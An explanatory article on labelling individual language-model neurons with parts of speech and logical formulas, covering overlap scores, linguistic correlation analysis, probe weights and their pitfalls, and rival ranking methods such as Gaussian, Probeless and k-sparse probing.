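# Labelling individual neurons with linguistic concepts and logical formulas

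## What does it mean to label a neuron with a linguistic concept?

A language model is a program that turns text into lists of numbers and computes with them, usually to predict the next word. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token's list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer calculates new lists from the previous ones. Training adjusts the model until it predicts well, but nobody assigns meanings to the numbers, so researchers label neurons to find out what the numbers have come to track. They take one neuron, which is one position in the list, compare its values on many words with the linguistic categories of those words, and attach the category that matches best, such as "verb" or "plural". Some attach a logical formula instead, such as "noun AND NOT plural".

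*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes the aim of most such labels as a human-readable approximation of the function from input text to the neuron's value. A good label lets a person predict which inputs will produce a high value. How the rest of the network uses that value is a separate question, and conflating the two causes much confusion in this field.

### Neurons and activations

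In this literature, a neuron is one position (or dimension) in one of a model's internal vectors, which are lists of numbers. Its activation is the number in that position for a given input. But researchers use "neuron" for positions in two rather different places.

Many researchers use "neuron" to mean a dimension of the hidden state, the vector that a layer outputs for each token. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used this definition for LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, widen the definition to any single dimension of any component's output. Under that definition, one layer of the base version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, outputs 768 neurons, and one of its attention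 heads outputs 64.

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, keep the word for something narrower. In a transformer, the design behind BERT and nearly all current language models, each layer contains a feed-forward block that computes

h = act(x W₁) W₂

Here x is the vector entering the block, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and act is a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The block's neurons are the outputs of act, before they are multiplied by W₂. There are typically four times as many neurons as dimensions in x.

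The choice affects what "on" and "off" mean. After a ReLU, zero is a natural off position. A hidden-state dimension also takes negative values, and the sign may carry information. Sajjad and colleagues mention a neuron in a translation model whose activation is positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones. A researcher who looked only at positive values would call it a present-tense neuron and miss its response to the past tense. Newer models add a complication because their feed-forward blocks multiply two branches together, and only one branch passes through the nonlinearity. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, studied Meta's Llama-3-8B and took their neurons from the other branch, which is linear. It has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or about 459,000 candidates for a label.

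### Tags and the probing dataset

The labels come from linguistic annotation. A tag is a category that an annotator, human or automatic, attaches to a word. Part-of-speech tags give the word's grammatical class, and morphological tags give features of its form such as number, person and tense. Here is the beginning of an example sentence from Sajjad and colleagues, with its tags spelled out:

| Word | Tag | Part of speech | Morphological features |
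|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | NNP | proper noun | singular |
| receives | VBZ | verb | third person singular, present |
| Netanyahu | NNP | proper noun | singular |
| in | IN | preposition | none |
| the | DT | determiner | none |
| capital | NN | common noun | singular |

The tag VBZ combines the two kinds of information, so a neuron that responds to "receives" can be labelled "verb" or "third person singular".

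A probing dataset is a collection of annotated text or images. Researchers record a neuron's activations on it and compare them with the annotations. The concept inventory is the fixed set of annotations they can use as labels. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used 10,000 pairs of sentences to study a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their inventory contained the part-of-speech tags and the 2,000 most common words in the dataset, with separate entries for the first and second sentences of a pair, plus four concepts for how many words the sentences share. Software usually does the tagging, so a label inherits the tagger's categories and mistakes.

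A neuron's label also depends on which word the tag belongs to. Dalvi and colleagues paired each word's activations with that word's own tag. Saki Norouzi and colleagues cut sentences short and used the tag of the next word, keeping only fragments where the original next word and ten completions by another model, GPT-4o-mini, all belonged to the same part of speech. A neuron for verbs therefore relates to verbs the model is reading in the first study, but to verbs it is about to produce in the second.

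### Firing and overlap

Activations are continuous and tags are yes-or-no, so many methods begin by choosing a threshold and counting the neuron as firing on every input where its activation is higher. Mu and Andreas set the threshold at zero for their language network, whose neurons come after a ReLU. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), a study of image classifiers, gave each neuron its own threshold, which its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of image locations.

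After that, the comparison is a matter of counting. Take an invented probing dataset of 1,000 tokens, of which 100 are verbs, and a neuron that fires on 50 tokens, 40 of them verbs:

| | Verb | Not a verb | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Neuron does not fire | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three scores summarise how well the label "verb" fits:

- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the tokens where the neuron fires and the label holds by the tokens where at least one of these is true: 40 / (50 + 100 − 40) = 40/110 = 0.36.
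- Precision is the share of tokens satisfying the label on which the neuron fires: 40/100 = 0.4.
- Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the label covers: 40/50 = 0.8.

These definitions of precision and recall follow Oikarinen and colleagues, who treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Treating the neuron as a detector of verbs would swap the two names, so comparing figures requires knowing which convention each one uses.

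Plain accuracy would be of little use here. The label and the neuron agree on 930 of the 1,000 tokens, but always predicting that the neuron doesn't fire would be right on 950. IoU leaves out the 890 tokens where the label doesn't apply and the neuron doesn't fire.

A label can easily score well on precision or recall alone. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires on pictures of pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall, since everything the neuron fires on is an animal, but its precision is only 0.5. The label "dog" has perfect precision and a recall of 0.67. Only "pet" scores 1 on both, and therefore on IoU. They also point out that a very common check, in which people judge whether a description fits a neuron's most strongly activating examples, measures only recall. It therefore cannot detect a label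 that is too broad.

IoU does not show the direction of the mismatch. Suppose a researcher lowers the threshold on the invented neuron until it fires on 200 tokens, 80 of them verbs. The IoU is 80/220, again 0.36, but precision is now 0.4 and recall 0.8, the reverse of before, even though the network has not changed. The threshold also limits how high the score can go. If the neuron fired on only 0.5% of the tokens, or five tokens, its IoU with the 100 verbs could not exceed 0.05, even if all five were verbs.

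### What "verb neuron" can mean

About four in five of the firings of the neuron in the table fall on verbs, so a person looking through its strongest examples would probably call it a verb neuron. Yet it stays below the threshold on 60 verbs out of 100, so someone using it to find the verbs in a text would miss most of them. The label "verb neuron" could mean that a neuron fires mostly on verbs or that it fires on most verbs, and either can be true without the other.

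Other researchers label a neuron using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a tag from activations. In the usual procedure, described in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018), researchers train the network on its main task, freeze its weights, record its activations on an annotated corpus, and train the classifier on those activations and their tags. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, so the weights indicate how much each neuron contributes to the prediction. Linguistic correlation analysis, which Dalvi and colleagues introduced, ranks neurons for a tag by the absolute value of these weights. A neuron can therefore rank high for "verb" because its activation is low on verbs and high on everything else. The probe also uses all the neurons together, so a neuron's rank depends on what the others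 contribute.

Neither the overlap scores nor the probe shows that the network uses the neuron for anything to do with verbs. Belinkov and Glass cite a translation study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues in which a classifier recovered tense from the network's internal vectors about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the translations had the right tense. Some of the tense information that the classifier recovered therefore had no effect on the output.

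To find out how a model uses a neuron, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and observe the effect on the output. The simplest such intervention is ablation, which sets the activation to zero or another fixed value. Ablating any part of a network may do some harm, so researchers compare the effect with that of ablating other parts. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compares zeroing its grammar neurons with zeroing random neurons, drawn with five different seeds. Saki Norouzi and colleagues also used random neurons as the control, and counted how often the predicted next word changed its part of speech. A neuron is a verb neuron in the causal sense if altering it changes the verbs the model produces or how the model handles verbs.

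A neuron's label in the causal sense can differ completely from its label in the other senses. For example, a neuron might fire on "to" and "will" and make a verb more likely as the next word. It would hardly ever fire on a verb, so an overlap score for the current word would give it some other label, but switching it off would disturb the verbs in the output. Another neuron might fire on every verb and nothing else, yet have no effect on later layers. Any report of a "verb neuron" therefore needs to specify how the label was measured.

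### From hand inspection to automatic labels

Belinkov and Glass trace the practice of labelling neurons by inspecting their activations to Jeffrey Elman, who around 1990 trained small recurrent networks on artificial sentences and observed hidden units whose activations followed grammatical relations such as agreement. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, inspected LSTMs that predicted *War and Peace* and the Linux source code one character at a time. One memory cell worked as a counter of line length, starting high and decaying until the next line break, and others switched on inside quotation marks or comments. A quotation cell kept track of a quotation over about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) reports a single unit that tracks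 whether a review is favourable. A threshold on that unit's value classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. A person had to find each of these units, and a few striking examples are weak evidence about thousands of others.

In 2017, Bau and colleagues automated the search for neuron labels in image classifiers. They assembled pictures annotated with concepts such as objects, parts, materials and colours, scored every neuron against every concept by IoU, and kept each neuron's top-ranked label if it scored above 0.04. Automatic labels for language networks soon followed. Dalvi and colleagues used probes to rank neurons in LSTMs, and Mu and Andreas then extended the image procedure to logical formulas and applied it to sentence pairs. In 2023, Bills and colleagues dropped the fixed inventory of concepts and had GPT-4 write a free description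 of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf note that only about 1,000 of these descriptions scored 0.8 or more when a model used them to predict the neurons' activations. Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, much recent work has moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a larger set of rarely active units. Researchers still use grammatical labels, as in the Llama 3 experiments of 2025.

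### A search always returns a label

Methods with a fixed inventory share a difficulty that no choice of threshold removes. In the notation of Mu and Andreas, slightly simplified, the label of neuron n is

label(n) = arg max IoU(n, C), over all concepts C in the inventory

The label is the concept with the highest score. Some concept always has the highest score or ties for it, so the search returns a label whatever the neuron computes. A neuron that fired at random on 50 of the 1,000 tokens would fire on about five verbs, for an IoU of 5/145, or 0.03. That is far below 0.36, but the search would still label the neuron with some tag.

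A minimum score, like the 0.04 that Bau and colleagues required, allows a neuron to go unlabelled, but a label that meets the minimum can still be wrong. In an image classifier that Mu and Andreas examined, the best single concept for neuron 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The score rose to 0.12 when they allowed formulas of three concepts, and to 0.17 with ten. The longer formulas included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places, and excluded football fields. The neuron responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest available concept. For another neuron, the search produced "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas looked at the pictures and concluded that it detects vertical rails, which their dataset did not annotate.

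The usual search for formulas examines only some of the candidates and may miss the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this problem, but even a provably best formula is only the best that can be built from the concepts supplied. Bau and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own method, where a neuron that matches an understandable concept scores badly if the concept is missing from the data. The gap may be harder to notice with language. A person can see rails in a picture even if the label is missing, whereas a network may divide up words in ways that grammar has no name for, a possibility Sajjad and colleagues raise in their survey. A search restricted to grammatical tags would still return one of those tags.

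## How does linguistic correlation analysis find the neurons for a part of speech?

Linguistic correlation analysis (LCA) ranks a network's neurons by their importance for predicting a given tag, such as "past-tense verb". Dalvi and colleagues developed the method on LSTMs trained either to translate sentences or to predict the next word. In the translation models, they studied the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. It has two layers, reads in both directions and produces 2,000 neuron activations for each word.

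### Training the probe

Dalvi and colleagues randomly selected 20,000 sentences from the text they had used to train the translation models. Tagging software labelled each word with its part of speech. They trained a linear probe on the network's activations for these words and tested it on 4,000 other sentences.

The probe is a logistic regression. It has one weight for every pairing of a neuron with a tag, so each word gets a weighted sum, or score, for every tag. The probe then converts the scores into probabilities:

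P(t | z) = exp(θₜ · z) / Σₛ exp(θₛ · z)

Here z is the word's vector of activations, θₜ is the vector of weights for tag t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tags. Training looks for the weights that minimise this loss:

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | zᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

The first term is small when the probe gives a high probability to the correct tag tᵢ of each word i. The other two terms penalize large weights. The L1 penalty, ‖θ‖₁, is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty, ‖θ‖₂², is the sum of their squares. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

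The penalties matter because a network often has several neurons that carry much the same information, and the data alone don't determine how the probe should divide the weight among them. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and their weights must add up to 6. Weights of 6 and 0 give an L1 penalty of 6 and an L2 penalty of 36. Weights of 3 and 3 give the same L1 penalty but an L2 penalty of only 18. The L2 penalty therefore spreads weight evenly over similar neurons. The L1 penalty doesn't determine how weight is split between identical neurons, but if one neuron is slightly more useful, it tends to get all the weight, and many other weights become exactly zero.

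Sajjad and colleagues describe earlier work that used only one penalty. Radford and colleagues used L1, which picks out a few specialised neurons, and Lakretz and colleagues used L2 to find groups of neurons that act together. Dalvi and colleagues expected to find both, so they combined the two penalties, a method called an elastic net.

They chose λ₁ and λ₂ by hand after trying a grid of values on English parts of speech. With no penalties, the probe was right on 94.01% of words. Setting only λ₁ to 0.001 reduced this to 82.80%, while setting only λ₂ to 0.001 reduced it to 93.71%. They settled on 0.00001 for both, which gave an accuracy of 93.40%, and used those values in every experiment.

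### From weights to a ranking

For a single tag, LCA ranks neurons by the absolute values of their weights. To decide how many neurons count as salient, it adds up these values, starting from the largest, until they reach a chosen share of the total. Dalvi and colleagues call this share the weight mass.

A ranking for parts of speech in general has to merge the lists for all the tags. The algorithm begins with a very small share of the weight mass, takes the top neurons that make up that share for each tag, and puts them at the head of the ranking. It then raises the share in small steps up to 100%, each time adding any neurons that have newly qualified. Here is an invented example with two tags and four neurons:

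| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for "noun" | 5 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight for "verb" | −1 | 1 | 2 | −6 |

The weight mass is 10 for each tag. At the start, neuron 1 covers the required share of the mass for "noun" and neuron 4 covers it for "verb", so both enter the ranking together. Once the share passes 50%, neuron 1 is no longer enough for "noun", so neuron 2 joins. Neuron 3 joins for "verb" once the share passes 60%.

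Neuron 4 is first in the list for "verb" despite its negative weight. The merging does not depend on how common each tag is, so the best neuron for interjections enters the merged list as early as the best neuron for nouns, even if the text contains hundreds of nouns for every interjection.

### How well the probe predicts tags

A ranking taken from the weights of a bad probe would be worthless, so Dalvi and colleagues first compared their probes with a simple baseline. The baseline ignores the network and gives each word the tag it most often has in the training data. A word that did not occur there gets the most common tag overall. These are the accuracies in percent, with "morphology" standing for finer tags that include features such as number and tense, and "semantic" for tags such as "event" or "location":

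| | French part of speech | French morphology | English part of speech | English semantic | German part of speech | German morphology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 92.8 | 89.5 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 89.3 | 83.7 |
| Probe on translation model | 93.2 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 87.3 |
| Probe on language model | 92.4 | 90.1 | 92.9 | 86.0 | 92.3 | 86.5 |

Dalvi and colleagues report that the probes beat the baseline everywhere except for French parts of speech in the language model. But by their own figures, the probe for French morphology on the translation model scored 88.0%, 1.5 points below the baseline.

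Even when the probe is more accurate than a list of words and their usual tags, the margin can be small. For English, the probe's 93.5% is only 1.9 points above the word list. Most of its accuracy could therefore come from neurons that help identify particular words, rather than neurons that represent a category such as verbs. The English semantic tags are better evidence, since the translation model's activations improve on the word list by 5.9 points.

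### Testing the ranking

To check the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept only a fraction of the neurons and measured how well the probe still predicted tags. They did this in two ways. In the masking test, they left the trained probe as it was and set all the other activations to zero. In the retraining test, they trained a new probe on the remaining neurons alone. The results for English parts of speech in the translation model, again in percent, were:

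| Share of neurons kept | Masking, top-ranked | Masking, bottom-ranked | Retraining, top-ranked | Retraining, bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| 15% | 78.3 | 17.9 | 90.5 | 84.8 |
| 20% | 84.1 | 21.5 | 91.2 | 87.2 |

Dalvi and colleagues take the large gap under masking as evidence that the ranking is correct, but the method itself makes such a gap very likely. The top neurons are the ones this probe gave large weights, so the same probe does badly without them. Keeping only the bottom tenth left the probe with very small weights, and it scored 15.8%. That is close to the 14.3% that a probe scored in the earlier grid when the penalties were strong enough to eliminate its weights.

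Retraining gives a very different result. A new probe trained on only the bottom 10% of neurons (200) reached 80.6%, so these neurons carry a good deal of information about parts of speech. The original probe gave them small weights because other neurons already supplied enough information to predict the tag. A low rank therefore doesn't mean that a neuron is uninformative.

Parts of speech are therefore "localised" in the top neurons only in a limited sense. A small set of neurons is nearly sufficient for predicting the tags, but other neurons also carry the information. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) reached the same view of newer networks in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, after finding many subsets of neurons that carry the same information. Dalvi and colleagues describe the information as distributed but skewed towards the top of the ranking. The retraining results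 support that description, as the top neurons did better than the bottom ones in every comparison.

The gap between the top and bottom 10% of neurons varies a lot. Averaged over part-of-speech tagging in three languages and English semantic tagging, the top 10% scored 12.8 points higher than the bottom 10% in the translation models and 25.5 points higher in the language models. The gap was largest for German parts of speech in the language model, where the top 10% scored 87.2% and the bottom 10% scored 41.7%. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation models spread information more widely, but add that the difference could come from the architecture, because their language models read in one direction only. This should also give the language models about half as many neurons, which would make the bottom 10% a smaller set.

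"Nearly sufficient" also needs qualification. The top 20% of neurons in the English translation model gave 91.2% accuracy after retraining, slightly below the word-list baseline of 91.6%. In German, the top 10% were enough to beat the baseline, with 91.4% against 89.3%.

### Focused and distributed tags

LCA also measures how many neurons a tag involves. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that make up the top 25% of the weight mass for each tag. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen neurons. The full stop, question adverbs such as "where", and German postpositions needed fewer than ten, and the names of months needed only a couple. They call tags that involve many neurons distributed and tags that involve few focused.

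The difference mostly follows the linguistic distinction between open classes, which readily gain new members, and closed classes, which rarely do. This may be because a probe can identify the months from twelve words, whereas there are thousands of nouns, with little in common except their grammar. The count also depends on λ₁, because a stronger L1 penalty concentrates the weight in fewer neurons. Comparisons between tags within one probe are therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

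Dalvi and colleagues found that some neurons served several related tags. Some ranked high for all forms of adjective, while others did so only for comparatives or superlatives. One neuron for the French future tense in the part-of-speech ranking corresponded to several in the morphological ranking, whose tags separate singular from plural. They conclude that the model represents a hierarchy of linguistic properties. Since the tags form a hierarchy, we would expect some overlap between the lists from any probe that predicts both sets well.

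Dalvi and colleagues also plotted the activations of individual top-ranked neurons on real sentences. The plot for neuron 1902 shows a sentence that begins "Supports the efforts of the Libyan authorities" and later mentions "funds misappropriated" under the former regime. The neuron has a high positive activation on "Supports" and a strongly negative one on "misappropriated". They describe it as focused on two types of verb, the third person singular present and the past tense, although "misappropriated" is a past participle here.

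Neuron 1902 shows why LCA sorts neurons by absolute weight. A probe can give this neuron a positive weight for the present-tense tag and a negative weight for the past-tense tag, and it will rank high for both. "Verb" is a loose label for the neuron, because its activation distinguishes present-tense verbs from past-tense ones.

Other neurons looked simpler. The ten words that most activated neuron 1925 were nine names of months and "presidential", which ranked sixth. Neuron 1960 responded to words such as "no", "nothing" and "neither". LCA can also find neurons for properties other than grammar. When Dalvi and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a word was near the beginning, middle or end of its sentence, the top neuron's activation was negative at the beginning, about zero in the middle and positive at the end.

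### Extending the method to pre-trained transformers

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied LCA to four larger models. BERT and XLNet are transformers that differ mainly in how they learn to predict words. ELMo is a recurrent model, and T-ELMo is a transformer version of it. For each model, Durrani and colleagues joined the vectors from all the layers into one long vector and trained a single probe on it. BERT and XLNet each have 13 layers of 768 neurons, counting the initial word embeddings as a layer, so each of their probes received 9,984 activations per word.

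They also replaced the manual choice of λ₁ and λ₂, which they had found cumbersome and error-prone, with an automatic search for the pair that maximises

S = 0.5 (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 (A_free − A_penalised)

A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies when only the top or bottom 20% of neurons remain. A_free is its accuracy without penalties, and A_penalised is its accuracy with the pair of penalties being tested. The search favours pairs that give a large gap between A_top and A_bottom without lowering the probe's accuracy much.

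With the chosen penalties, the top 20% of BERT's neurons gave an accuracy of 90.16% for parts of speech under masking, compared with 28.45% for a random 20% and 16.86% for the bottom 20%. The search had selected penalties that make this gap large, so its size is weak evidence for the ranking, though Durrani and colleagues present it as confirmation. The gap nearly vanished in T-ELMo on CCG supertags, which are detailed codes for a word's syntactic role. There, the top, random and bottom neurons gave accuracies of 71.31%, 68.23% and 67.11%. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to information about complex tasks being spread redundantly over the network.

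Next they looked for the smallest set of top neurons that could nearly match the full network. They retrained the probe on the top 1% of neurons, then the top 2%, and so on, until its accuracy came within half a point of its accuracy with all neurons. Besides parts of speech, semantic tags and CCG supertags, they tested chunking, which marks whether each word begins or continues a phrase.

| | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
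|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Parts of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |

About 4% of BERT's neurons were enough to predict parts of speech with 95.86% accuracy, compared with 96.04% using all of them. The two syntactic tasks required more neurons in every model, and Durrani and colleagues conclude that syntax is less localised than word-level information.

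Other differences between the tasks may explain part of this result. There are 1,272 supertags but only 44 parts of speech, and the ranking has to include the best neurons for every tag. The L1 penalty selected for BERT's supertags was also a hundred times weaker than the one for parts of speech, which would leave the weights less concentrated. The number of tags can't fully explain the result, though, since chunking has only 22 tags and still required more than twice as many neurons as parts of speech.

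The models also differed in where the top neurons were. In XLNet and T-ELMo, most of the top neurons for parts of speech came from the lower layers, while those for supertags came from the final layers. BERT's top neurons for every task were spread through all its layers. XLNet used far fewer neurons for each tag than the other models, but about as many in total. Its tags must therefore share fewer neurons, which Durrani and colleagues suggest would make its behaviour easier to predict. In all four models, some tags were focused in a few neurons, such as interjections and the particle "to", while others were distributed across many, such as plural proper nouns.

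The 2023 study by Durrani and colleagues added RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and two multilingual models. It also examined fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a specific task such as judging sentiment. After fine-tuning, the top neurons for linguistic tags moved to lower layers in RoBERTa and XLNet but stayed in the higher layers in BERT. In the multilingual models, the neurons for a given tag were distributed similarly across the layers in English, German and French.

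### Why a large weight may not mean an important neuron

All these findings depend on treating the size of a neuron's weight as its importance. One problem is that the weight also depends on the scale of the neuron's activations. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 on every verb and neuron B has an activation of 10, and both have an activation of 0 on every other word. The two neurons contain the same information. To add 5 to the score for "verb", the probe needs a weight of 5 if it has only neuron A, but 0.5 if it has only neuron B. Judged by weight, A would seem ten times as important as B.

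If the probe has both neurons, the penalties reverse their order. The L1 penalty for adding 5 is smallest when B has a weight of 0.5 and A has a weight of zero. Neuron A detects verbs perfectly, but it now ranks last because its activations are small.

The usual remedy is z-normalisation, which subtracts each neuron's average activation and divides by its standard deviation so that all neurons vary by the same amount. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) compares LCA on raw and normalised activations from BERT and XLNet, and concludes that anyone using probes needs to account for normalisation. Sajjad and colleagues repeat the advice in their survey, noting that neuron variance differs strikingly from layer to layer.

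Correlated neurons share weight in the probe, which lowers their rank even after normalisation. Suppose ten neurons have identical activations that mark every verb, and their weights must total 6. The L2 penalty divides the total evenly, so each gets 0.6. An eleventh neuron that marks only some irregular verbs, and has no duplicates, might get a weight of 2 and outrank all ten. The elastic net keeps groups of similar neurons in the probe, as Dalvi and colleagues intended, but the larger the group, the lower each member ranks.

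A neuron can even get a large weight without carrying any information about the tag. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explain how in a paper on brain imaging, where researchers had been reading the weights of classifiers as maps of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, consider two measurement channels, one with a signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and one with the disturbance alone. Subtracting one channel from the other recovers the signal. The same thing can happen with two neurons if A responds to verbs and also to late positions in the sentence, while B responds only to late positions:

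| Word | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, early in the sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb, early in the sentence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noun, late in the sentence | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Verb, late in the sentence | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron B has the same activations on nouns as on verbs, so it can't distinguish them on its own. But the difference A − B identifies verbs perfectly, and a probe that uses it gives the two neurons weights of 1 and −1, so LCA would rank them equally for "verb". In another example, Haufe and colleagues construct data in which the best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. They warn that the sign of a weight can also mislead, because a positive weight doesn't show that a channel is more active when the signal is present.

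Neuron B does help the probe, so LCA isn't wrong to rank it highly as an input to that probe. The mistake would be to call it a verb neuron on that basis. Plotting the activations, as Dalvi and colleagues did for neuron 1902, would expose the mistake at once, but nobody can inspect thousands of neurons this way. Haufe and colleagues propose a correction for linear models. For a single output, it multiplies the weights by the matrix of covariances between the channels:

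a ∝ Σ θ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, θ is the vector of weights, and a measures how strongly each channel reflects the signal that the model extracts. For the four words in the table, the correction gives neuron A a positive value and neuron B zero. Haufe and colleagues also show that the weights of a single output can be read directly, without the correction, if the channels are uncorrelated with each other. Language models are unlikely to meet that condition, because Dalvi and colleagues recovered a lot of information about parts of speech from neurons at the bottom of their ranking.

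These problems probably affect comparisons between layers the most. When Liu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of T-ELMo, layer 1 was the best for parts of speech, but layers 2 and 3 were almost as good. Durrani and colleagues argue that their single probe over all the layers gives a sharper answer, because it takes most of its top neurons from layer 1. But if the three layers contain nearly the same information, the probe can get it from any of them. The sharper answer may then partly reflect the scale of the activations and the choice of penalties, which influence how the probe divides weight among the layers.

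The probe's weights carry some information about which neurons matter. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that the neurons LCA ranked highest in multilingual BERT usually predicted grammatical features better than random neurons did. For small sets of neurons, however, LCA's probe did better with a rival method's ranking than with LCA's.

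## Do different ranking methods pick the same neurons?

Different ranking methods pick the same neurons far more often than chance would predict, but their lists differ, and some pairs of methods share few neurons. The overlap depends largely on each method's assumptions about what an important neuron looks like.

### Scoring sets of neurons with a Gaussian probe

LCA trains one probe on all the neurons and reads their importance from its weights. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) instead score a set of neurons by how well a probe predicts the tag from that set alone, in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. They expected this to be more robust, because a probe's weights also depend on the variance of the neurons, the correlations between them and the penalties used in training.

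There are too many possible sets of neurons to test them all. One layer of BERT has 768 neurons, which form 294,528 pairs and vastly more sets of ten or fifty. A greedy search avoids testing most of these sets by finding the best single neuron, then the neuron that adds most to the first, and so on. But an ordinary probe must be trained separately for each candidate set. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues estimate that choosing 50 neurons this way would require training about 38,400 probes.

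Their solution is a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of a feature, such as past or present for tense, they fit a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the activations of the words with that value:

p(z | v) = N(z; μᵥ, Cᵥ)

Here z is a word's vector of activations, μᵥ is the average vector for the value v, and Cᵥ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. Bayes' rule then turns these distributions into a prediction:

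P(v | z) = p(z | v) p(v) / Σᵤ p(z | u) p(u)

The probe for a subset of neurons keeps only the entries of μᵥ and Cᵥ for those neurons. Each step of the greedy search adds the neuron that most increases the probability of the correct values on held-out words.

The Gaussian probe can also use information that a linear probe misses. Suppose a neuron's activation stays near zero on singular nouns but is strongly positive on half of the plural nouns and strongly negative on the other half. Its average is about zero for both singular and plural nouns, so a linear probe gains nothing from it, but the Gaussian probe can use the difference in spread.

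Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to 36 languages. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, about 35 of the 768 neurons were enough, on average, to capture most of the information about a feature. In fastText, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector, about ten were enough. Two BERT neurons largely separated the English past tense from the present. Because accuracy can mislead, the researchers relied mainly on mutual information, which measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the feature. In Latin, for example, the probe was right on slightly over 65% of words, but always guessing the most common value would have done about as well, and the mutual information was close to zero.

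### Comparing averages without a probe

Antverg and Belinkov proposed a much simpler method, which they call Probeless. It scores neuron n by how far its average activation differs between the values of a feature:

rₙ = Σ |qₙ(v) − qₙ(w)|, over all pairs of values v and w

Here qₙ(v) is the neuron's average activation on words with the value v. If the feature has only two values, the ranking depends only on the difference between the two averages. This method requires no training and no choice of penalty.

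The method avoids one of LCA's errors because it scores each neuron separately. In the earlier example, a probe gives neurons A and B weights of equal size, although only A distinguishes verbs from nouns. Neuron A averages 1.5 on the verbs and 0.5 on the nouns, so its score is 1. Neuron B averages 0.5 on both, so its score is 0.

The method is still sensitive to the scale of the activations. A neuron that is always 0 on singular nouns and 1 on plural nouns gets a score of 1. Another neuron might range from −50 to 50 and average 2 higher on plural nouns. It would get a score of 2, even though it would barely help to tell singular from plural nouns.

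### Limiting a probe to k neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use k-sparse probing, in which a linear probe may give a nonzero weight to at most k neurons:

minimise L(θ) subject to ‖θ‖₀ ≤ k

L(θ) is the probe's prediction loss and ‖θ‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights. Setting k to 1 tests whether a single neuron can predict the tag. Raising k until the accuracy stops improving estimates how many neurons the probe needs to predict the tag. An L1 penalty also reduces the number of neurons, but unlike a limit of k nonzero weights, it shrinks the remaining weights, which can make the probe less accurate.

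A k-sparse probe assumes that a weighted sum of a few neurons can identify the tag. As with the Gaussian method, the number of possible neuron sets grows rapidly with k, so for larger k researchers need a shortcut, such as first shortlisting the neurons with the largest differences in average activation.

These methods treat duplicate neurons differently. In the earlier example of ten identical neurons that mark every verb, the difference of averages gives all ten the same high score, so they could fill the first ten places. A greedy search or a k-sparse probe gains nothing from a second copy, so it selects one of the ten and fills the other places with different neurons. The two top-ten lists could then share only one neuron, even though both methods worked correctly.

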